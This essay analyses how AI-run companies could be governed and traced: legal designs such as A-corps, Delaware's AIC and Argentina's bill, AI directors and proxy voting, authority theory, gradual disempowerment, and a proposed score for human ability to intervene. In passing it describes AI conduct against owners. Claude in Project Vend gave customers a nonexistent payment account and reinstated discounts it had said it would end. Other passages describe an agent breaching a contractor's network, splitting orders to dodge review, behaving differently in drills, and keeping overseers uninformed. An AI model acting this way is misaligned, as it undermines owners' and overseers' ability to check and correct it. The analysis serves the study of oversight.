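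The check would need to be stricter than most online registration now. An agent could submit a fabricated passport or company certificate, so Knobel wants to suspend remote company formation until there are reliable ways to detect fakes. In the meantime, the human would appear in person, perhaps at a police station or a bank. Countries could also require that person to live locally, or have a licensed professional confirm that the person exists. The European Union would first have to change its law, which requires member states to allow online formation of at least private limited companies.

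An agent could still hire someone to turn up. Knobel accepts this because there would at least be a person to pursue legally. For someone tracing control, though, that person's name would be like the chief executive's name that a bank records when it can't find an owner. It would show who was answerable for the company, but not who, or what, was running it.

American tax law already has a limited version of this requirement. A company usually needs a federal tax number to hire staff or open a bank account. To apply, it must name a *responsible party* on Form SS-4, meaning someone who controls the company or its funds. Unless the applicant is a government body, the responsible party must be an individual, not another company.

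This form is a good place to start when someone announces that an AI agent has formed its own American company. If the company has a tax number, the application should have named a person. If that person controls the company or is standing in for someone else, a human took part. If the person doesn't exist, the application was false. But the form doesn't prevent Bayern's method, because the founder could truthfully name herself and leave later. She would then have to be replaced as the responsible party, but the method assumes there is nobody to replace her.

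### Three designs for AI-run companies

Some lawyers and governments would rather create a legal form for AI-run companies than try to keep AI out. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would be run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. The proposal starts from the problem that it can be very hard to tell which AI system did something. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an AI agent to speed up the home internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems, and one of these agents breaks into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist.

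An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key, and an action would count as the company's only if it carried the key or a permission derived from it. The manager could let one agent spend up to $100 and another only inspect the network settings. A bank or supplier would check these permissions against a public registry. After an accident, investigators could trace the permission back to the manager's key, then to the A-corp, then to its human owner. Unlike an ordinary share register, these records would show which key authorised a particular decision as well as who owns the company.

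Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to discipline AI systems directly, as well as through their human owners, who would normally have limited liability and could not watch everything. Whatever an AI manager is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and it loses both if its A-corp has to pay damages. So it has reason to obey the law and to share its key only with systems that have the same goals. Managers that choose badly will tend to run out of money. Competition disciplines ordinary firms in roughly the same way and has a similar weakness. A manager that could achieve its goal with one large fraud might not care what happened to the company afterwards.

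Delaware has proposed a trial of the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, in which an AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs and keep a log of its activities. John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez described the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (July 2026). Both have a stake in it, since Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Each AIC would have a single member, "a person or an entity", which would have to keep it adequately funded. A committee including state officials and the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court would decide which companies to admit. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it, and the programme would end after 30 months unless legislators acted.

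The most radical of the three is a bill from Argentina's government, which would replace a 1972 companies law and create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run, with human shareholders optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous type would need two people, according to legal analyses of the draft. A representative would sign anything that requires a person's signature, and a promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

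Here is what someone tracing ownership would find under each design:

| Design | Owner | Who could be liable besides the company |
|---|---|---|
| A-corp | One or more identifiable humans | The owners, up to the value of their stake, and beyond it in cases such as fraud |
| Delaware's AIC | One member, human or not | The member, if it underfunds the company or uses it for fraud or a wilful violation of law |
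| Argentina's original bill | Possibly nobody | The promoter, for obligations at formation |

Like Bayern's founder, the Argentine promoter is present at the start and may be gone by the time anyone investigates. The representative stays but does not necessarily decide what is in the documents they sign for the company.

### Changes to the Argentine bill

At a Senate committee hearing on 11 August 2026, reported in Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen objected that the bill as a whole served only to limit business owners' liability. Matías Álvarez, the head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, replied that it kept the country's defences against money laundering and met international standards. That may be formally true, since banks could record the name of the company's human representative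 even if it had no shareholders.

Eight days later the government backed down in part. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, said automated companies would need someone responsible for them. The newspaper presents this as a complete reversal and says the original text did not specify a responsible human. Stanciuc's account of the representative and the promoter seems to contradict that description of the text, but both could be right if neither of those people had to answer for what the software did later.

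The change may also be smaller than it sounds. Bullrich spoke of physical people being responsible, but also of requiring at least one *legal* person on the governing body, with the competence to control automated systems. A legal person can be a company. If the final wording allows that, someone tracing control might find that the responsible party is another company, and then have to trace who controls that one.

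The wording was not final in August. On 27 September, ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still described the plan as a bill and reported experts' warnings that it would turn Argentina into a laboratory of artificial impunity.

### Could one AI company own another?

If AI-run companies can own each other, they can form chains and pyramids as other companies do, and perhaps loops. All three designs for these companies let them own property, which would normally include shares in each other unless the rules about owners prevent it.

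The A-corp has the strictest ownership rule, which is that humans must own it. Read literally, this would bar one A-corp from owning another, but a looser reading would allow a chain of A-corps with a human owner at the end. Arbel and colleagues consider whether AI systems would set up a new A-corp for every copy of themselves. They expect registration and funding costs to discourage this, which suggests they don't think the ownership rule would prevent it. They also allow an A-corp to give its digital permissions to another A-corp. One AI-run company could therefore manage another without owning any of it, and ownership records would not show the connection.

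Delaware's phrase "a person or an entity" appears to allow one AIC to be the sole member of another, although the committee could refuse to admit it. Such a chain would weaken the plan's main protection for creditors, which is the member's duty to keep the company funded. If the member is an AIC with little money, the creditors' claim may be worth little unless they can also reach whoever is above it. The chain could form a loop only if the original member could transfer its membership to a company lower down. The legislature could prevent both problems by requiring a human at the top of every chain, with a duty to fund all the companies below.

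Argentina's original bill made shareholders optional, so a company could have no human owner even without a loop of companies owning each other. An AI-run company could probably also own another company under the bill. The planned change would make someone responsible for each company but would not necessarily give it an owner.

### State bans

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws probably don't stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the LLC, and the software owns nothing and has no rights of its own.

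Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It is less clear whether the ban would cover Bayern's LLC, which has no formally appointed manager, only a contract requiring it to follow the software's output. A court might well decide that this makes the software its manager.

The ban would also be hard to apply to companies formed elsewhere. If Ohio passed it and Delaware went ahead with its experiment, an AIC formed in Delaware could try to do business in Ohio, and courts would normally apply Delaware law to decide who may manage it. Ohio could still refuse to let such companies operate there, but it would first have to identify them.

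## When humans own the firm and AI makes the decisions

A law that requires every company to have a human owner settles who holds the legal rights, but the owner may still leave every decision to software. Tracing ownership doesn't show who makes the decisions either. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* notes that the method of La Porta and colleagues, which traces voting stakes above a fixed threshold up the ownership chain, identifies "formal authority rather than functional influence". Identifying who actually decides requires examining who has the information and whether anyone above can act on it in time.

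### Why a better-informed subordinate decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can have the right to make a decision without effectively controlling it. The paper calls this right *formal authority* and effective control *real authority*.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and its managers, can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. At first all the projects look alike to both of them, and some are so bad that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing. Each then tries to find out more. If the superior learns the facts, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because she can expect to gain something from it. If neither learns anything, they don't carry out any project.

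Let B be the superior's profit from her favourite project, and c the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite. The closer their aims, the closer c is to 1. If she learns the facts with probability E and he learns them with probability e, her expected profit, before the cost of her own effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × c × B.

If E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and c is 0.7, she chooses the project 20 percent of the time, he chooses it 72 percent, and nothing happens the other 8 percent. She gets about 70 percent of B on average. She could have overruled him every time, so a record of legal rights would show her in complete control.

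Whether she should check more depends on what she would gain. By learning the facts she gets B instead of e × c × B, a gain of 37 percent of B in this example. If the subordinate is replaced by an AI system that nearly always has the facts (e = 0.99) and nearly always recommends what she wants (c = 0.95), the gain falls to about 6 percent of B. Checking takes time, so a sensible owner might hardly check at all.

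That is fine if she is right about c. In the model, both sides know how closely their aims match, but an owner of an AI-run firm has to guess. If c is really 0.5, checking is worth about 50 percent of B, more than eight times what she thought. An owner who rarely checks has few chances to find out that she is wrong.

In the model, supervision also discourages effort, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled works less hard to find good projects. This is a reason to give human managers more freedom, but it may not apply to AI, since how thoroughly a system searches depends largely on how much computing time the company pays for. If it doesn't, owners lose less by closely supervising an AI manager than a human one.

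A subordinate can gain real authority without any change in the superior's rights. This can happen when the superior has too many matters to deal with, or too little time before a decision is due. It can also happen when there are several superiors, because each gets only part of the benefit of stepping in and they may all have to agree first. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, by which time they usually have to approve it.

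The subordinate may also prefer to keep the superior uninformed. In one version of the model, he can share information that makes it easier for her to investigate. If he learns the facts 90 percent of the time, he gains from sharing only if her favourite project would give him more than 90 percent of what he gets from his own. So the better informed he is, the less reason he has to help her investigate. An AI system would follow this pattern only if it pursued a different objective from the owner's, but the owner may not be able to tell whether it does.

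### What keeps the right to overrule worth having

A superior who knows nothing about the projects can still demand evidence. Suppose there are three possible projects, one of which would lose her money, and her subordinate can supply proof that she can easily check. If she refuses to approve any project until he shows that it is not the losing one, she rules out the worst result, though he still chooses between the other two. The demand achieves nothing if she has only his word. The same applies to an owner who asks an AI manager whether a contract is safe. A copy of the contract and the supplier's accounts would help her, but a summary from the same system would add little.

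She can also let the subordinate go ahead without approval and keep the right to stop him later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Stopping a project under way is expensive, so she does it only when letting it continue would lose more. If undoing a decision costs $3 million, she will leave any mistake that costs less in place. Aghion and Tirole's examples of regaining control late and at a high price include takeovers and fights over shareholders' votes, such as Rockefeller's campaign to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana.

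### AI that recommends how to vote

Fund managers vote at so many shareholder meetings that they have long bought voting recommendations from *proxy advisers*, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm told staff it would stop using them for American companies, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). The arm manages more than $7 trillion, according to Private Banker International. It replaced the advisers with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ.

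Accounts differ on how much Proxy IQ, JPMorgan's internal AI platform, does. Torrenzano's (2026) commentary, *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, said that JPMorgan would rely "solely" on it. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* said it would cover all aspects of American voting. But Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describe a narrower role in which Proxy IQ manages the voting process, analyses data from over 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. This account is the most specific of the three, and in it humans make the final decisions.

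The portfolio managers can therefore overrule the platform on any vote. These reports came out before the spring voting season, so they could not show whether the managers do. The workload gives some reason to doubt it. If each meeting had ten items and each item took five minutes, the work would take 2,500 hours, more than a full working year for one person. A portfolio manager would probably study a few contested votes closely and accept the recommendation on the rest.

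Many fund managers presumably treated the proxy advisers' recommendations in much the same way, so the move may not have reduced human judgement much. It brings the recommendations in-house, where JPMorgan can inspect and change the system that makes them, but a flaw in that system could affect votes at thousands of companies in the same season.

For someone tracing control, nothing has changed. JPMorgan appears as the shareholder with the votes, just as it did before.

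### An AI director in Kazakhstan

In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the state's wholly owned sovereign wealth fund. The fund announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that SKAI had voting rights and would analyse regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. At the end of 2025, SKAI was one of eight board members. The other seven included the prime minister, who chairs the board, and four independent human directors.

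SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The attendance record doesn't show how SKAI voted, whether its vote ever decided anything, or whether the other directors ever outvoted it. They could easily do so. If a decision needs five of the eight votes, SKAI's vote changes the outcome only when exactly four of the other seven members are in favour.

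The AI's vote may matter less than the work AI does before the board meets. According to the same report, the board used AI in 2025 to process information about the matters before it, analyse data and prepare recommendations. If the human directors rely on that material, the AI has some real authority over all their votes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this influence would grow with the number of agenda items and shrink if the directors did their own research.

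It is also uncertain whether SKAI can legally be a director. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural persons on a board. The fund replied that under its special law, the government elects the board. Ospanov answers that this determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. He advises investors who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court strikes down a decision because SKAI took part.

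He also points out that although a director may not delegate the job, people have to upload SKAI's documents and set up its participation, and someone may have to sign its ballots. In 2025 the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in absentee form, with members voting without gathering. Whoever prepares SKAI's inputs could have considerable influence over its vote without being listed as a director.

The government can overrule the whole board. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for Kazakhstan's national railway, calls SKAI an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis" and adds that the government can dismiss any director or the chief executive early. On 1 December 2026 the government appointed a new chief executive, as Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*. The same day, the country's president criticised ineffective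 boards of directors and gave the government a month to prepare reforms of the fund, which has $96 billion in assets. This shows that a single owner with clear authority can still intervene from above the board, though none of it is evidence that anyone overruled SKAI.

The fund owns all of the railway and approved all its directors. Tracing the railway's shares would correctly lead to the fund and then to the state, but SKAI would not appear in the chain. The fund says it generally stays out of the railway's ordinary commercial decisions, so SKAI probably has little influence there.

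### AI that runs the business

The best-documented attempts to let AI run a whole business have been very small. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. Anthropic reports in *Project Vend* (2025) that the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and at one point told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

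Claude also gave employees a discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. When one of them questioned this, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic or Andon Labs could have overruled Claude or taken over the pricing at any time, but they let most of its decisions stand because they wanted to see what would happen.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had better tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The shop did better financially, though the new chief executive approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. The AI managers were once ready to sign a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed in advance. An employee stopped the plan, without needing any position in the shop's hierarchy, by telling the managers about a 1958 American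 law that bans trading in onion futures.

These experiments took place among colleagues who were watching for mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how well owners would supervise a larger business. Simpler software already manages far more people. Davis (2026) writes in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. On such platforms, algorithms hire, evaluate, pay and dismiss the workers. The companies have ordinary shareholders and human boards, who could change the algorithms but could not review each dismissal.

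Arbel and colleagues think the point of delegating to AI is that people don't have to make every decision themselves. In completing a long task, they write, an AI system makes countless decisions that no human "conceives of, reviews, or ratifies". An owner who wanted to approve each one might as well do the work herself. The useful question about an AI-run business is therefore which decisions its owners would want to reverse, and whether they could.

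### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people can formally direct them, for example through votes and property, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers, who can refuse an order or report a crime, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and competition favours those that don't wait for human approval. The changes also reinforce each other because companies that gain power this way can press for laws that suit them.

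The founder who controls C through A and B, with 51 percent at each level, shows how this could work in a chain of companies. Her power to replace the boards is useful partly because people at each level understand the business, tell her what is wrong and carry out her orders. Suppose AI systems gradually take over their jobs. At first she reads every major contract, later only the ones a system flags, and eventually just a monthly summary. By then nobody else in the group knows how C works, and any replacement for its AI manager would probably be another AI. If she insists on slower decisions, C loses business to competitors. She still has 51 percent at every level, and nobody has taken away any of her rights.

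A serious objection is that AI could make owners stronger. The founder could have her own AI adviser read every contract in all three companies for a fraction of what auditors would charge. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who can get information more easily finds out more, and so decides more often. Small shareholders could benefit even more, since they seldom find it worth reading a company's papers before a vote. Managers have also been better informed than owners for a century, and courts, auditors and takeovers have kept most of the profits flowing to shareholders.

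It is a good objection, and it means disempowerment is not automatic. But an owner who cannot judge the contracts herself also cannot easily judge her adviser, so some of the real authority passes to the adviser. That is harmless if its advice is faithful, but she has to establish somehow that it is. Even a faithful adviser would not solve the problem of competition if acting on its warnings made C slower than its rivals. And courts and auditors protect owners partly because they are staffed by people who don't depend on the company's managers.

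The argument seems weaker for a founder or a government with a clear majority, who can give orders directly, than for pension savers, who have to get an institution to act for them. It is still a prediction, and the cases so far are too few and too recent to test it.

### Scoring a chain by whether people can intervene

Scores based on stakes would not register the founder's loss of influence, because her stakes never changed. One could instead score a chain by whether people can still step in. The measure below is an illustration, not an established method. For each link in the chain, it records three things:

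1. Who holds the right to decide?
2. Who exercises it in the ordinary course of business?
3. How likely is it that a human can reverse the result in time?

The third is based on the decisions that the people at the top would reject if they understood them. A link's score is the fraction of those decisions for which it does its part before the result becomes final, whether that part is noticing the problem, passing on the order to stop, or carrying out the order.

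Suppose an intervention has to pass through three links with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Out of 100 bad decisions, the last link fails on 50, so people can reverse at most 50, however good the other links are. They reverse 50 if the other links fail only when the last one does. If the links fail independently, 90 interventions get past the first link, 72 past the second and 36 past the third, for an overall score of 0.36. In the worst case, no two links fail on the same decision, so 10 interventions fail at the first link, 20 at the second and 50 at the third, and people can reverse only 20.

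The upper limit resembles the weakest-link rule, but that rule uses the smallest stake as its score by convention. Here the minimum is an upper limit because every link has to work, and the true figure is usually lower.

The inputs also differ. Someone with 51 percent at every level could score close to 1 on each link if she is attentive, while someone who owns 100 percent at every level but never reads a report could score close to zero. The length of the chain also matters, which it doesn't under the weakest-link rule. Ten independent links that each work 90 percent of the time give an overall score of 0.35.

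A second route can raise the score above the ceiling. Suppose the people at the top can also suspend the AI system directly, and this works for 60 of the 100 bad decisions. If the two routes are independent, people reverse 36 decisions through the chain and about 38 of the remaining 64 directly, for a total of about 74. The total could be as low as 60, if every decision they can reverse through the chain can also be reversed directly, or as high as 96, if no decision can be reversed both ways.

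Two routes help much less when they share a part. If both start with the same alarm, and it sounds for only half of the bad decisions, adding more routes that depend on that alarm can't raise the score above 0.5. This is a reason to be wary of using one AI system to monitor another that runs on the same underlying model, since both may miss the same things.

### From pension savers to an AI-run subsidiary

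Suppose 100,000 people save for retirement through a pension fund. The fund owns 60 percent of a listed holding company, and unconnected investors own the other 40 percent. The holding company owns all of a warehouse business that an AI system runs. The scores in the last column are invented:

| Link | Who holds the right | Who usually exercises it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers to trustees | Savers, who elect the fund's trustees every four years | The trustees | Near 0 |
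| Trustees to holding company | The trustees | An AI system that recommends votes, which staff approve | 0.9 |
| Holding company to subsidiary | The holding company's directors | An AI system that drafts their resolutions | 0.8 |
| Inside the subsidiary | The subsidiary's human directors | The AI manager | 0.5 |

The usual methods work on this chain. The fund is entitled to 60 percent of the subsidiary's profits. Under the weakest-link rule, the fund also has 60 percent control, so by that measure there is no wedge between its votes and its profits. Under the majority rule, it has full control. La Porta and colleagues would have put the company in their miscellaneous category, which includes pension funds.

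Over a year, the AI manager sets prices, hires contractors and signs leases. The holding company's directors approve a budget that another AI system drafted. The fund's voting system recommends re-electing those directors, and the staff accept the recommendation along with several thousand others. The subsidiary makes $10 million, and each company pays out everything it receives. The fund gets $6 million, or $60 for each saver, and the other investors get $4 million.

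All the money ends up with people, directly or through the funds they save in, but it is possible that no human made a decision about the business all year. The law would treat the approvals given by staff and directors as decisions, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms they were only rubber stamps. People did decide at some point to install the three AI systems, and perhaps set limits on what they could do. Those earlier choices amount to some human control, but less as circumstances move away from anything people had in mind when they made them.

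Suppose the AI manager cancels the lease on a warehouse, and the cancellation becomes final after ten days. If the trustees would object, their chance of stopping it is 0.36, assuming the links are independent. They have no direct power over the subsidiary, but they can call the holding company's chairman, who knows that they can remove him. The savers' chance is close to zero, because the next election of trustees may be years away. Some could perhaps move their money to another fund, but that would not stop the cancellation.

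The scores also show where a change would help most. Making the trustees' link perfect would raise their overall chance only from 0.36 to 0.40. Requiring a human signature and a 30-day delay before the subsidiary gives up a lease might raise the last link from 0.5 to 0.8, and the overall chance to about 0.58. The same delay would be pointless for a customer refund, which is cheap and easy to correct, so a company would need separate scores for different kinds of decision.

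### Data and ways to cheat

Share registers contain almost none of the information needed for this measure. An investigator would need the companies' own records of who proposed each decision, who approved it, what the approver changed and how long the review took. She would also need to know when each kind of decision becomes impossible or too expensive to undo. Outsiders rarely have access to the companies' records, so in practice a regulator, an auditor or a large investor would have to demand them.

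How often people overrule the AI is a misleading measure of their oversight. If portfolio managers accept every recommendation, the recommendations may be excellent, or nobody may be reading them. A better test is to mix deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones, and stop any that get through before they do harm. If reviewers catch 10 out of 50, their score for noticing problems is 0.2, even if they signed every page.

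Testing the rest of the chain would require drills in which someone at the top gives an order and others time how long it takes to reach the bottom. Drills should cover the whole chain at once, because testing each link separately doesn't show whether the links fail together. They also need to be fairly frequent, because a link that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about 6 percent of the time. For rare decisions, such as selling the company, there may never be enough cases to give a reliable figure.

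A company that wanted a high score could get one in many ways. It could announce drills in advance or hold them only for easy decisions. It could pay someone to make trivial changes to the AI's recommendations, which would look like active supervision. If purchases above $1 million need human review, an AI manager could avoid review by splitting a $5 million order into ten parts, even if no one intended it to. An AI system that could tell a drill from a real order might respond differently to the two.

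Surprise drills run by outsiders would make some of this harder, as would weighting decisions by the money or the number of people involved. But even a high score earned honestly would show only that people could step in. They might never do so, like the heir who never reads the reports from the companies in her pyramid.
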